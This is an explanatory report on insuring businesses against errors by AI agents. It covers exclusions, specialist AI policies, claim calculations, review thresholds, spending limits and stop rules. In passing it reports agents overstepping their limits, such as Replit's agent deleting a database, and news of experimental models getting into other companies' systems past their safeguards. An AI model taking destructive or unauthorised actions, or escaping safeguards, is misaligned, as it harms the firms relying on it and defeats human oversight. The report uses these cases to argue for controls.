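Suppose the retailer's agent invents a step in the instructions for assembling a shelf, and the shelf falls on a customer. A general liability insurer would probably pay under the ordinary form. It probably wouldn't pay if the policy included the CG 40 47 endorsement, but the CG 40 48 endorsement would leave the injury covered. If the agent instead falsely told a customer's employer that she was a thief, either endorsement would probably exclude the claim.

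These exclusions are broader than they first appear, because US courts often read "arising out of" as requiring only a loose causal connection. Even if an employee had checked the agent's draft, missed the invented step and approved the text, the insurer could still argue that the injury arose out of generative AI.

None of the three forms affects the refund claim, since general liability insurance never covered lost money. Two exclusions from the insurer W. R. Berkley are broader. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one, form PC 51380, as an absolute AI exclusion for professional liability, directors' liability and fiduciary liability (which concerns the management of other people's money). The other applies to general liability and other lines, and excludes losses from the use, deployment or development of AI.

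PC 51380 matters more for agents than the ISO forms do, because clients who lose money usually claim against a firm's professional liability insurance. PC 51380 could remove an accountant's cover for a wrong tax return filed by an agent, which is the kind of mistake the policy was meant to insure. The policy might still cover the same mistake if ordinary software made it.

### Cover written for AI

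The simplest way to add AI cover is an *endorsement*, a clause that changes an existing policy. Cowbell builds AI cover into Prime One, a cyber policy with limits of up to $10 million for companies with revenue between $250 million and $1 billion. But an endorsement may cover only part of a loss. Leung and colleagues give the example of a fake video of an executive that persuades staff to transfer money. An endorsement may pay for the response to the video, but recovering the money still depends on the crime policy.

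Stand-alone policies start from the AI's behaviour instead of a security event. The main products differ considerably in what they promise.

| Product | Trigger | Limit | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC | An agent causes harm, for example by leaking data or inventing facts | $50 million | Audit against AIUC's own standard |
| Armilla | AI doesn't perform as intended, and the firm becomes liable | $25 million per organisation | A lower limit for each model |
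| Munich Re aiSure | AI misses a guaranteed level of performance | Set for each guarantee | Regular reporting |
| Cowbell | An "AI Incident" | No figure in launch reports | Review of monitoring, autonomy and governance |
| Harbor | An agent fails or causes a loss | No figure in launch reports | Harbor monitors the agent |

AIUC sells insurance to both agent vendors and their customers. Fortune gives two examples of errors the insurance might cover: a sales agent exposing customers' personal data, and a finance assistant misquoting tax information. The voice-AI company ElevenLabs obtained cover for its agents through AIUC's certification, according to *ElevenLabs Introduces AI Agent Insurance for Enterprise Voice AI Deployment*. AIUC writes the standard, issues the certificates and sells the insurance, so it gains from certifying more agents but also bears losses if they fail. An update to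 an agent can make its certificate out of date, so a buyer should check which version the certificate covers.

Armilla's policy covers legal costs and liabilities when AI doesn't perform as intended, for example when it makes errors or hallucinates, according to Coverager's *Armilla launches AI Liability Insurance*. Armilla (2026) raised the limit to $25 million in January and describes the policy's scope as "all risks", but a liability policy wouldn't reimburse the retailer's own refunds. It would be more useful to PocketOS, whose customers lost their bookings.

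Armilla and the Lloyd's insurer Chaucer offer a coordinated pair of policies, called Vanguard AI, to reduce disputes between insurers. Chaucer's policy pays first for losses from computer break-ins, outages and failures of technology services. Armilla's covers losses from an AI system's errors or actions when no cyber event has occurred. The two insurers agree in advance how to divide a loss that involves both policies, and each policy has its own limit, so an AI claim doesn't use up the cyber cover.

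#### Cowbell's "AI Incident"

Cowbell announced its stand-alone policy in November 2026, for sale from 1 January 2027. It covers both a firm's own losses and claims others make against it. According to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026), an AI Incident occurs when an agent exceeds its authorised scope, acts without required approval, exposes data, produces inaccurate or unsafe output, or fails to operate within established controls. Manipulation by an attacker, unstable behaviour, model drift (a gradual decline in performance) and discrimination also count.

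The policy may pay to investigate and contain an incident, correct wrong output and replace money the firm can't recover. It also covers usage charges if an agent gets stuck in a loop or a thief uses the firm's account to run AI models. *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) describes a case in which an accounts agent misreads approvals and pays for cancelled orders. A supplier then goes into liquidation, and the firm can't get all its money back. In another case, a bookkeeping agent files clients' tax returns with outdated rates, and the clients sue.

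Cowbell sells the policy on a *non-admitted* basis, which means state regulators generally don't approve the wording or prices. This lets an insurer offer new kinds of coverage quickly, but if a non-admitted insurer fails, state guarantee funds usually don't protect its customers.

#### Guarantees and monitoring

Munich Re has offered aiSure since 2018. Under aiSure, a vendor guarantees its customers a certain level of performance, and Munich Re backs the guarantee. Leung and colleagues note that the price depends on volume.

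Suppose the retailer's vendor had guaranteed that no more than 1% of refund cases in a month would end in a wrong refund, and had promised $80 for each one above that level. The agent handles about 16,667 cases a month, so the guarantee would allow 167 wrong refunds. If the 525 wrong refunds were the only ones in March, the vendor would owe $80 for each of the 358 above the limit, or $28,640. The retailer wouldn't have to show whether the update or its own instructions had caused them, unless the guarantee excluded errors caused by bad instructions.

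Such a guarantee works well for frequent small errors but badly for rare disasters. An agent that handles 16,666 cases correctly and deletes the retailer's customer database in the next one still easily meets the guarantee, because its error rate is only 0.006%.

Harbor, which launched in October 2026, combines insurance with monitoring. Insurance Journal's *Harbor Emerges From Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk* (2026) reports that Harbor's software checks every decision an agent makes against the client's rules and blocks the ones that break them. Harbor also reassesses an agent whenever its model, tools or data change, then insures the remaining risk. A reassessment after the update might have caught the retailer's problem, but the blocking probably wouldn't have, because no rule prohibited refunds for late parcels.

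### What insurers say they cover

Leung and colleagues compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products, endorsements and exclusions. For each of the 1,430 combinations, three people independently judged from public materials whether the product covered the threat, excluded it or left coverage unclear. They settled disagreements by discussion and usually chose the more cautious answer if they still couldn't agree.

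| Public position | Combinations | Share of all | Share of those with a position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | 243 | 17.0% | 52.7% |
| Silent or unclear | 127 | 8.9% | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 6.4% | 19.7% |
| None found, or not relevant | 969 | 67.8% | n/a |

According to their public materials, AIUC covered 44 of the 55 threats, Armilla 30 and Munich Re's aiSure 12. Berkley's PC 51380 excluded 39. The ISO exclusions ruled out only three, but the researchers counted only threats that the published wording directly captured and warned that a literal reading could exclude many more.

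The coding is based on what insurers say in public, not on their contracts. If a product page mentioned "hallucination", the researchers counted it as covered, even though the contract might define the word narrowly or exclude the most expensive cases. They describe their count of covered threats as an upper limit and expect that a study of actual contracts would find substantially fewer. The method also gives higher counts to products with broad descriptions, since a phrase like "AI agent failure" can count as cover for dozens of threats. AIUC's count is nearly four times aiSure's, but its cover may not be nearly four times as good.

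The researchers also cite a companion study that compared the same threats with 3,054 public AI incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven products claimed to cover model drift, which appeared in none of the incidents. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most common recent threat. This suggests that the threats insurers choose to cover don't closely match the public record of harm. Firms may still have a use for drift cover, since drift may be less newsworthy than fraud.

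Claims records would be better evidence of what insurers pay, but Leung and colleagues found no published record of how claims developed over time for any product offering AI cover. Insurance Business reports a 2026 survey by the broker Gallagher in which one in five insurance professionals said their customers had already suffered AI-related losses. The survey result doesn't show how many of those losses led to claims or how many claims insurers paid.

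### Taking the refund claim through a policy

Suppose the retailer has a policy with the $25,000 deductible and $1,000,000 limit used earlier to calculate its premium. The policy covers the retailer's own losses from an agent's wrongful payments and the cost of investigating them.

The retailer must first give its insurer *notice* of the loss. Policies commonly require notice as soon as practicable, so the retailer should contact the insurer when it discovers the refunds on 10 March rather than wait weeks to learn the total. Some courts excuse late notice if the delay didn't harm the insurer, but others enforce strict deadlines, especially for policies that cover only claims reported within the policy period. The retailer should also get the insurer's consent before hiring investigators. If the insurer refused to pay the investigators' $9,000 bill for lack of consent, a $26,000 payment would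 fall to $17,000.

The insurer may also ask what the retailer knew when it bought the policy. A month before the update, a supervisor had cancelled ten refunds for late parcels. If the retailer applied for cover after that and answered "no" to a question about earlier errors, the insurer might try to reduce the payment or cancel the policy.

Next, the retailer has to provide evidence. The policyholder generally has to prove that the loss falls within the cover, and the insurer that an exclusion applies. The retailer can supply the payment records, traces, dated instructions and reviewers' verdicts on a sample of 200 refunds. The two sides also need to agree that the sample is large enough or pay for more reviews.

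#### Trigger and cause

The claim then has to meet the policy's *trigger*. Cowbell's published list shows how much the exact wording matters. The agent had permission to pay up to $500, so it didn't exceed a spending limit or skip a required approval, and nobody manipulated it. The retailer's best argument is probably that the agent produced inaccurate output when it described first-time customers as valued.

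That might establish an AI Incident without the insurer covering the refunds. Insurance Journal says Cowbell's cover for lost funds applies to manipulation, unapproved actions and control failures, and doesn't mention inaccurate output. The retailer would have to argue that paying people who weren't valued customers was an unapproved action, or that its vague instructions were a failed control. Otherwise the insurer might accept that an incident occurred but pay only for the investigation. A buyer should read the definitions of the incident and of each covered loss together.

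A trigger based on whether the AI performed "as intended" has a different problem, because the retailer and the vendor may have intended different things. The vendor could argue that it designed the agent to use judgement and the agent did so. The contract could avoid this argument by using the competent-clerk question that the retailer put to its reviewers.

The cause of the wrongful payments matters less if the policy's trigger covers all of them. The update and the vague instructions both contributed, but neither removes cover for the refunds.

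#### Amount

Under the broader policy, the insurer would owe one of three amounts, depending on the disputed refunds.

| Disputed refunds | Wrong refunds | Investigators | Covered loss | Insurer owes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All proper | $36,000 | $9,000 | $45,000 | $20,000 |
| Half wrong | $42,000 | $9,000 | $51,000 | $26,000 |
| All wrong | $48,000 | $9,000 | $57,000 | $32,000 |

The deductible makes the disagreement matter more, since the highest loss estimate is 27% above the lowest but the highest payment is 60% above the lowest. The insurer could also argue that the retailer hasn't proved any disputed refund wrong and offer $20,000. A contract that named the reviewers and the voting rule in advance would leave much less to dispute.

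The vendor's $4,000 credit may also change the payment. If the policy subtracts recoveries from the loss before applying the deductible, the three amounts fall to $16,000, $22,000 and $28,000. If it instead lets the retailer use recoveries to cover its deductible first, the insurer still owes the original amounts and the retailer keeps the credit.

An insurer that has paid a claim can often pursue whoever caused the loss, a right called *subrogation*. It generally gets no better rights than its customer had. Since the vendor's contract makes the credit the retailer's only remedy, the insurer couldn't recover the update's $18,000 share from the vendor. The insurer might object if the retailer left the vendor and gave up the credit without asking it first.

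#### Grouping

The amounts above treat the week as one event. If each $80 refund were a separate event, none would exceed the $25,000 deductible and the insurer would owe nothing. The insurer would also owe nothing if each day were a separate event, because the $51,000 loss averages about $7,300 a day.

The retailer would rather have very large losses counted as several events. Suppose two faults each cost $1 million. If they count as one event, the insurer pays its $1 million limit. If they count as two, it pays $975,000 for each, or $1.95 million in total, unless the policy also caps the total for the year.

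Policies group losses with phrases such as "one event" or "one originating cause", and English courts usually read "originating cause" more widely. Neither phrase fits agents perfectly, since a model update might be the originating cause of refunds, insulting emails and deleted files. The retailer could ask the insurer to group losses as the retailer's own loss records do, by the step that failed and the change that triggered the error. They should agree on the rule before a loss occurs, while neither side knows which rule would favour it.

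### Excluding failures of the provider's model

Excluding failures of the underlying model would reduce an insurer's accumulation risk, but the exclusion is very hard to apply to a single claim. Of the 525 wrong refunds in the middle estimate, replays showed that 25 happened because of the update alone, 400 happened because of the update and the vague instructions together, and 100 would have happened with the old model.

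| What the exclusion removes | Wrong refunds still covered | Loss including investigators | Insurer owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every refund the update contributed to | 100 | $17,000 | Nothing |
| The update's Shapley share | 300 | $33,000 | $8,000 |
| Only refunds due to the update alone | 500 | $49,000 | $24,000 |

On the same facts, the retailer could therefore receive $24,000 or nothing. The usual rule for combined causes is that the exclusion prevails, so the retailer would probably receive nothing unless the policy provides otherwise.

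It is also unclear what counts as a failure of the model. The updated model may have worked as its provider intended, even if it led to more generous refunds than the old one. Another retailer might have wanted that. Because a language model chooses each of the agent's actions, an insurer could describe almost any agent error as a model failure. If the exclusion were read that broadly, it would remove most of the cover the retailer had bought.

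The insurer would also have trouble proving its case, because it would need to rerun the complaints on the old model, which the provider may have retired. Armilla suggests that buyers ask whether their policy sets out how to determine what was "caused by AI" or leaves the insurer to decide after a loss. The same question applies to the phrase "caused by the model".

A better exclusion would depend on something both sides can observe. For example, it might apply only if the provider publicly withdraws an update within 30 days. Leung and colleagues point out that a trigger such as a withdrawal or an outage may not match the losses that customers actually suffer. A provider might withdraw a harmless update or leave a damaging one in place. For a single buyer, a lower limit on losses linked to one model would probably be fairer than a complete exclusion. The insurer and the retailer could still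 disagree about which losses count, but the retailer would receive something.

### Insuring one job at a time

An annual policy leaves most of these questions unsettled until after a loss. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes settling more of them before each job begins. Its Agentic Risk Standard (ARS) is a set of rules for holding and releasing money when somebody hires an agent.

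The user and the agent's operator first sign an agreement that sets out the task, the fee, the deadline and how to judge the result. The user then puts the fee in *escrow*, where a third party holds it until the work passes that check. If the work fails, the user gets the fee back.

Escrow is enough for a job like making slides, where the user mainly risks the fee. When the agent also handles the user's money, an underwriter can offer to insure that money. In the paper's example, a user wants an agent to convert $10 to Canadian dollars for a $2 fee. The underwriter charges a $0.20 premium and requires the agent's operator to deposit $1 as *collateral*, which the operator may lose if the job goes wrong. The $10 is released only after the required approvals, and the agent then submits the bank's receipt as evidence. If the exchange fails in a way the agreement covers, the user files a claim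 and is reimbursed for the loss up to an agreed limit. A user who declines the insurance can still go ahead, but must explicitly accept the risk.

The retailer pays its vendor $240,000 a year for 200,000 cases, or $1.20 a case. If it held those fees in escrow, it would get back only $630 for the 525 wrong refunds. It would need the underwriting to recover the $80 payments themselves. Somebody would also have to judge each refund, and reviewers would disagree about the same cases as before unless the agreement defined "valued customer". The main benefit for the retailer might be having to write that definition before the agent could pay anyone.

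Hua and colleagues tested the idea on 5,000 simulated jobs with an average failure rate of 15%. When the underwriter knew the risk of each job and added nothing to the premium for costs or profit, 44.6% of users bought cover, and users' average loss fell by 61%. When it doubled the premium, those figures dropped to 12.6% and 24%. Requiring collateral also prevented 12% to 23% of failures, because some risky jobs never went ahead.

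The underwriter lost $1,412 when it charged exactly the expected loss as its premium. The paper concludes that an underwriter has to charge more than that. The advice is sensible, but this result only weakly supports it, because such an underwriter should break even on average and one run could easily end slightly below zero by chance. The cost of misjudging risk was much clearer. An underwriter that mistook every risky job for a safe one charged no premium, attracted 82% of users and lost $67,483.

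Hua and colleagues say they didn't calibrate the simulation to real failure rates. Their measure of users' losses also excludes the premiums users paid, so the 61% overstates how much better off users were. The simulated jobs failed independently of one another, so the results leave out accumulation risk.

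## Using loss estimates to decide what agents may do

The manager deciding whether to keep the refund agent now has most of the necessary figures. Xu and colleagues consider automation worthwhile if its expected benefit exceeds the premium, the cost of controls and the risk that stays with the firm. The manager should also require that the firm be able to survive the worst plausible loss, because the average loss can be low even when a single loss could ruin the firm.

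### Whether to deploy the agent

Suppose the alternative is to give the work back to human staff. Each year, the agent saves $300,000 in wages, after the vendor's fees, and avoids $20,000 in staff errors. The $20,000 is net of the agent's own small, scattered mistakes, which the estimate of loss events leaves out. The retailer spends $50,000 a year on controls, meaning human review, testing and monitoring.

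| Item | Amount a year |
|---|---|
| Wages saved | $300,000 |
| Staff errors avoided | $20,000 |
| Insurance premium | −$62,051 |
| Expected losses the retailer keeps | −$29,667 |
| Controls | −$50,000 |
| **Net benefit** | **$178,282** |

The least certain number in the estimate has little effect on the answer. If the chance that a loss event costs $2 million were 4% instead of 2%, the premium and retained losses would together rise by about $33,200, and the agent would still be worth $145,000 a year. If the agent saved only $150,000 in wages, the same change would turn a gain of about $28,300 into a loss of $4,900. Whether a rough loss estimate is good enough for a firm's decision therefore depends on how much the agent saves.

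The agent fails the survival condition, though, if the retailer can't raise $1,000,000, the amount it would owe from a $2,000,000 event after the insurer had paid its limit. Such an event has about a 1.3% chance of happening each year, so it adds only about $13,300 to the average annual cost, but the chance over ten years is about 12%. A retailer that could raise only $600,000 would go out of business and wouldn't benefit from the agent's later savings.

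The retailer would probably do better to reduce the size of the largest possible event than to buy a higher limit. Suppose its payment system caps the agent's payouts at $150,000 a week. Even a fault that went unnoticed for three weeks would then cost less than $500,000. If the largest event is $500,000 and the capital charge stays the same, the premium falls to about $51,300 and the expected retained loss to about $16,700. The net benefit rises to about $202,000, and the retailer never pays more than its $25,000 deductible for a single event.

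### When a person should check an action

Call the probability that a refund is wrong *p*, the loss if it is wrong *L*, the cost of a review *c*, and the share of errors that reviewers catch *k*. Without a review, the expected loss is *pL*. With one, the retailer pays *c* and still suffers the errors that the reviewer misses, for an expected cost of *c* + (1 − *k*)*pL*. A review is therefore worthwhile when

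*p* > *c* ÷ (*k* × *L*)

If a review costs $4 and catches 90% of errors, the thresholds are:

| Loss if the action is wrong | Review pays if the chance of error is above |
|---|---|
| $80 | 5.6% |
| $500 | 0.9% |
| $2,000,000 | 0.0002%, or 1 in 450,000 |

Nobody can estimate an agent's error rate precisely enough to use the last row, so an action that could cost $2 million should always go to a person or be impossible for the agent to take. A refund of less than about $4.44 isn't worth reviewing even if it is certainly wrong.

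*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) proposes a simpler rule. The agent asks a person whenever its confidence is low, the action is irreversible or the cost exceeds its spending limit. The guide counts sending an email as irreversible, and the refund agent emails every customer, so following the rule literally would require 200,000 reviews a year, costing $800,000. The rule makes more sense for rare and destructive actions.

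The formula assumes that a reviewer can remove errors but not add them. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) instead assumes a fixed error rate for reviewed items. If 1% of refunds are wrong after review, whatever the agent's own error rate, the thresholds become 6% for an $80 refund and 1.8% for a $500 one. The threshold for the $500 refund has doubled because a tired or careless reviewer can also turn a correct decision into a wrong one.

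#### When the probability is wrong

Probability estimates are *calibrated* if, for example, events given a 5% chance happen about 5% of the time. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) studies agents that estimate their own chance of being right and decide when to ask for help. It proves that, in its model, the expected cost rises with any consistent bias in those estimates, whether the agent is too confident or too cautious.

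The refund week shows how much an agent's overconfidence could cost. By the middle estimate, 52.5% of the 1,000 refunds were wrong, more than nine times the threshold for review. Checking all of them would have cost $4,000 and prevented about $37,800 of losses. But an agent that readily described first-time customers as valued might have estimated a 1% chance of error and sent no refunds for review.

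The retailer can guard against this by measuring error rates itself, separately for each kind of case, from a random sample that people have checked. It should measure them for whole decisions. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* warns that reliable probabilities for each small piece of text don't guarantee a reliable one for the whole document.

#### When the reviewer approves everything

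Reviewers who see hundreds of correct refunds in a row tend to stop looking closely. If they catch only 30% of errors, the threshold for an $80 refund rises from 5.6% to 16.7%, and most reviews cost more than they save. The retailer can measure how many errors its reviewers catch by adding known mistakes to their queue. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) also recommends that reviewers give their own judgement before they see what the agent recommended.

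Sending reviewers more cases can leave a company worse off. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer whose reliability falls as the number of cases grows. Suppose a retailer's reviewer checks 100 refunds of $80 a day, of which 20% are wrong, and catches 90% of the errors. The reviews prevent $1,440 of losses and cost $400. The retailer then adds 300 refunds with a 6% error rate, which seem just worth checking if the reviewer still catches 90% of errors. If the extra work lowers that rate to 50% for all refunds, the reviews prevent $1,520 of losses but cost $1,600, so the retailer would be better off without them.

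Reviewers with limited time should start with the cases where a check is expected to save the most, as *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves for its own model. These aren't always the cases most likely to be wrong. Checking a $500 refund with a 2% chance of error saves $5 on average after the cost of the review, while checking an $80 refund with a 10% chance saves $3.20.

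*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises firms to convert any threshold into an expected number of cases for people to handle. If the retailer flags 2% of its cases, reviewers handle about 77 a week, which costs $16,000 a year. A storm or a faulty update that produced 1,000 flagged cases in one week would give them thirteen times their usual work when careful review mattered most. The retailer needs a plan for that week, such as holding refunds until someone has time to review them.

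### Evidence that selective review works

Xu and colleagues attached estimated losses to 1,000 real traces from coding agents, then used the traces to compare methods of choosing what to check. They judged each method by the average loss in the worst 5% of cases.

| When a check takes place | Episodes checked | Average loss in the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| The agent uses a delete, database or financial tool | 25.7% | $5,018 |
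| A panel of AI judges recommends it | 51.3% | about $3,100 |
| The claim it should avoid exceeds its cost | 18.8% | about $3,100 |

The last method cut the worst losses by 72% compared with no checks, and it matched the AI panel with little more than a third as many interventions. At $80 a check, having fewer interventions would save about $26,000 over the 1,000 episodes.

As in the pricing test, the losses came from the researchers' own formulas. Their method used the same formulas to choose cases, which gave it an advantage over the panel. The result supports weighing each check against its cost, but it doesn't show that a firm would get the same protection from checking 18.8% of its cases when real losses don't follow the formulas.

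Checks can also cost more than they are worth. In Xu and colleagues' artificial portfolio, checks reduced the share of episodes worth insuring from 100% to 91.6% when the insurer charged nothing extra for extreme losses. They raised the share from 51.5% to 67.5% when the insurer charged heavily for those losses.

More accurate premiums alone did not change the worst losses, because a premium moves a loss to someone else without preventing it. The simulated customers couldn't respond to a high price by making their agents safer, so the test provides little evidence about whether real customers would. It does show that a firm shouldn't count buying insurance as a safety measure.

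### Limits, stages and stop rules

A weekly spending limit protects the retailer much better against a disaster than against a bad week like the one in March. Suppose the agent paid 2,100 refunds of $80 that week, including the 1,000 for late delivery, for a total of $168,000. At a steady pace, it would have reached the $150,000 limit near the end of the week, so the limit would have prevented only about $4,500 of the $42,000 loss. A separate limit of $5,000 a week on refunds for undamaged goods would have stopped the agent on the first day. But limits set too low delay proper refunds, so someone has to raise them before busy periods.

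The retailer can also extend the agent's permissions in stages. At first the agent drafts refunds and a person approves each one, which protects the retailer and tests the agent at the same time. The upper limit on its error rate is again about 3 divided by the number of error-free cases, which the retailer can compare with the review thresholds:

| Permission | Error-free cases needed before reviews stop paying |
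|---|---|
| Refunds of $80 | 54 |
| Refunds of $500 | 338 |
| Actions that could lose $2,000,000 | 1,350,000 |

The cases have to resemble the agent's future work, and the count restarts when the model changes. Requiring a perfect record would also rule out many good agents. An agent that is wrong 2% of the time has about a two-in-three chance of making at least one error in 54 cases, so the retailer may prefer a larger sample that allows a few errors. No realistic record would justify the last permission.

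A *stop rule* states in advance what evidence will halt the agent. Suppose reviewers check 20 random refunds every day and the agent stops if three or more are wrong. If the normal error rate is 2%, the rule would stop an agent that is working normally about once every 140 days. In the bad week, when 525 of the 2,100 refunds were wrong, the rule would have had a 91% chance of stopping the agent on the first day. Stopping it that day would have limited the loss to about $6,000 instead of $42,000. The checks cost $29,200 a year, and the $50,000 for controls covers both them and the reviews of flagged cases.

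A rule based on recorded loss events should usually wait for more than one event before stopping the agent. At the estimated rate of two-thirds of an event a year, stopping after any event would interrupt the agent in about half of all years. Three or more events in one year would be good evidence that the estimate was too low, since at that rate they would occur by chance in only about 3% of years. A single very large loss should still stop the agent immediately, because another could occur while waiting for statistical evidence.

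The rule works only if somebody can act on it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* says each important decision needs a named owner, who should be held accountable for an action only if they have the authority to stop or narrow it.

### What firms changed in 2025 and 2026

Replit and Railway both responded to agent errors by limiting the damage an agent could do instead of relying on the agent to behave better. After its agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database in July 2025, Replit began automatically separating development databases from live ones. Fortune reports that the company also improved its rollback system and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but can't change code. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway extended its 48-hour delay on deletions after the PocketOS incident.

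In December 2025, an outage affected Cost Explorer, a service that helps Amazon's cloud customers track their spending. According to a news report collected by the AI Incident Database, the outage lasted 13 hours and anonymous employees blamed Kiro, an AI coding tool. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls and said that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It still made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. Amazon could do this without first settling who was to blame, because a second reviewer can catch mistakes by both people and agents.

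Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* reports that Amazon's shop had separate outages in March 2026, including a six-hour one that blocked checkout. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, cites a Financial Times report that senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon denied requiring this. It also said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI-written code caused none of them. The case is therefore weak evidence that Amazon changed its approval rules.

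Some firms have restricted their agents in response to incidents at other companies. Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026) reports that several banks did so after experimental OpenAI models got into systems at the AI company Hugging Face and elsewhere. The banks now limit how long agents can work, keep passwords and records out of the agents' reach, and prepare to keep operating if they have to shut an agent down.

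Loss calculations don't seem to have driven all these decisions. Amazon said it added safeguards "not because the event had a big impact (it didn't)", and the banks were responding to events elsewhere. Adding a control without a loss estimate is sensible when the control is cheap and the possible loss is large. But many firms still lack such controls. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports a survey in which 70% of organisations let agents act without human sign-off, while only 49% could audit every action. Firms need to be able to audit agents' actions to estimate losses from errors reliably.

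### Charging losses to the department that runs the agent

If the retailer's operations department keeps the $300,000 saving while head office pays for the agent's mistakes, the department has an incentive to give the agent more work and wider permissions. The retailer could charge each loss to the department's budget. The charge would be zero in about half of all years, but a $1,000,000 loss, which the manager could reasonably have expected once in 75 years, might use up the entire budget.

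A fixed internal premium gives a steadier signal. The retailer could charge the department $91,718 a year, which is the insurance premium plus the expected retained loss, and recalculate the charge whenever the agent's permissions change. Accepting the weekly spending limit would lower the charge to about $67,900, saving the department almost $24,000 a year, even in years without a loss.

Charging departments for actual losses also encourages people to hide them. Suppose a manager discovers a $10,000 loss that an audit would find only 20% of the time. If the retailer charges the department $10,000 whether the manager reports the loss or an audit finds it, hiding it costs the department $2,000 on average. For reporting to be cheaper, the retailer would have to charge more than $50,000 for a concealed loss that an audit finds. If it charged only $1,000 for a reported loss, a penalty of a little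 over $5,000 would be enough. The retailer should also have someone outside the department draw the daily sample of refunds, so that the record doesn't depend on managers reporting their own losses.

### Losses that never reach the record

Lawyers may reasonably advise against writing down the cause of a loss, because a memo stating that the retailer's vague instructions contributed to 475 wrong refunds would help the vendor in a dispute. Trout and colleagues want governments to adjust liability and court disclosure rules so that firms gain less by withholding their findings, and to accept voluntary, anonymised reports, as NASA does for aviation. They also warn against giving firms blanket immunity in exchange for a safety certificate, because that immunity could remove the pressure to keep improving.

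Even honestly kept records capture some kinds of harm better than others. A wrong refund leaves a payment that somebody can find, but a customer who is wrongly refused one may shop elsewhere without complaining. Suppose the retailer makes its agent stricter, and wrong refunds in a bad week fall from 525 to 50 while the agent refuses 600 valid refunds. Recorded losses would fall by $38,000, although the agent would be making more mistakes than before and customers would be $48,000 worse off. For this reason, the daily sample should include refusals.

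The deployment rule also leaves out harm to other people unless they can make the retailer pay for it. Suppose the agent's errors cost customers $200,000 a year more than staff errors would, and no customer claims compensation. The retailer still gains $178,282 and keeps the agent, even though it and its customers together lose about $21,700. If customers recovered half their losses, the retailer would still gain about $78,300. It would have a financial reason to stop using the agent only if customers recovered nearly 90%.

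Xu and colleagues' method has the same limitation, because it orders a check only when the expected reduction in *claims* justifies the cost. It also lowers the expected claim when records make it hard to show that the agent caused the harm. An agent with poor logs could therefore receive fewer checks than an equally dangerous one with good logs. That may be right for an insurer, but a deployer deciding what to check should use the full loss, including harm that nobody could prove the agent caused.

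### Does insurance make agents safer?

Insurers have good reasons to reduce their customers' losses, and Trout and colleagues argue that they do. Their main evidence is that *loss ratios*, the share of premiums spent on claims and related costs, are more than 20 percentage points lower for the best quarter of the 20 largest US cyber insurance groups than for the market as a whole. They think accurate pricing alone can't explain a gap that large.

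A quarter of 20 groups is only five, and luck could easily produce a gap of that size. If all 20 were equally good but chance gave their loss ratios a standard deviation of 20 points, the five lowest ratios would average about 24 points below the mean and about 49 points below the five highest. The actual gap between the best and worst quarters was 53 points in 2019 and 74 points in the ransomware surge of 2020, but chance differences can also be larger in a year of larger claims. The evidence that some insurers are better than others would be more convincing if the same ones stayed in the best quarter year after year.

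Skill wouldn't settle the question either, because an insurer's loss ratio can fall without any reduction in losses. An insurer that collects $1 million in premiums and pays $700,000 in claims has a loss ratio of 70%. If it raises its premiums to $1.4 million and its customers suffer the same attacks, the ratio falls to 50%. It can also lower the ratio by turning away careless firms, which then have the same accidents without insurance. Trout and colleagues attribute the later narrowing of the gap to higher premiums.

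They also cite a survey of German businesses, reported by the insurer Allianz Commercial, in which cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years among insured firms and by 250% across the economy. This is better evidence because it compares losses directly. If both groups started from the same level, insured firms ended with about half the losses of the economy as a whole. But firms that buy cyber insurance may be more careful to begin with, and insurers reject some of those that aren't, so we can't tell from the survey how much of the difference is due to what insurers taught their customers.

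Trout and colleagues acknowledge that scholars generally doubt that cyber insurers reduce harm by improving security. They cite Wolff's book *Cyberinsurance Policy* (2022) and two papers co-written by Nurse, one of which examined insurers' application forms. Scholars are sceptical partly because insurance can encourage crime, since an insured victim may be better able to pay a ransom. This objection applies to fraudsters who manipulate an agent but barely applies to accidental errors, because insuring the retailer doesn't make a faulty model update more likely.

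Fire insurance is a more hopeful comparison. US property insurers use scores for local fire services and building codes when they set premiums, and Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that adopting up-to-date codes saves $11 for every $1 spent. The estimate is strong evidence for the codes but weaker evidence that insurance leads towns to adopt them, because it doesn't show how many did so to get lower premiums.

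Insurance could also make each agent safer while increasing total losses. Trout and colleagues mention a survey in which about 60% of business leaders had slowed their adoption of AI because they feared errors. If insurance reduced losses per case by 20% but led firms to give agents twice as many cases, total losses would rise by 60%. Whether that was bad would depend on what the agents replaced and who bore the losses.

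An insurer could test its own effect more directly by offering free testing and help with repairs to a random half of its customers, charging both halves the same premium, and comparing the number and size of their losses a year later. Until someone publishes such a comparison for agents, the retailer should expect a safety benefit only from specific things its insurer makes it do, such as retesting after every update or enforcing a spending limit, and it could do most of these without buying a policy.
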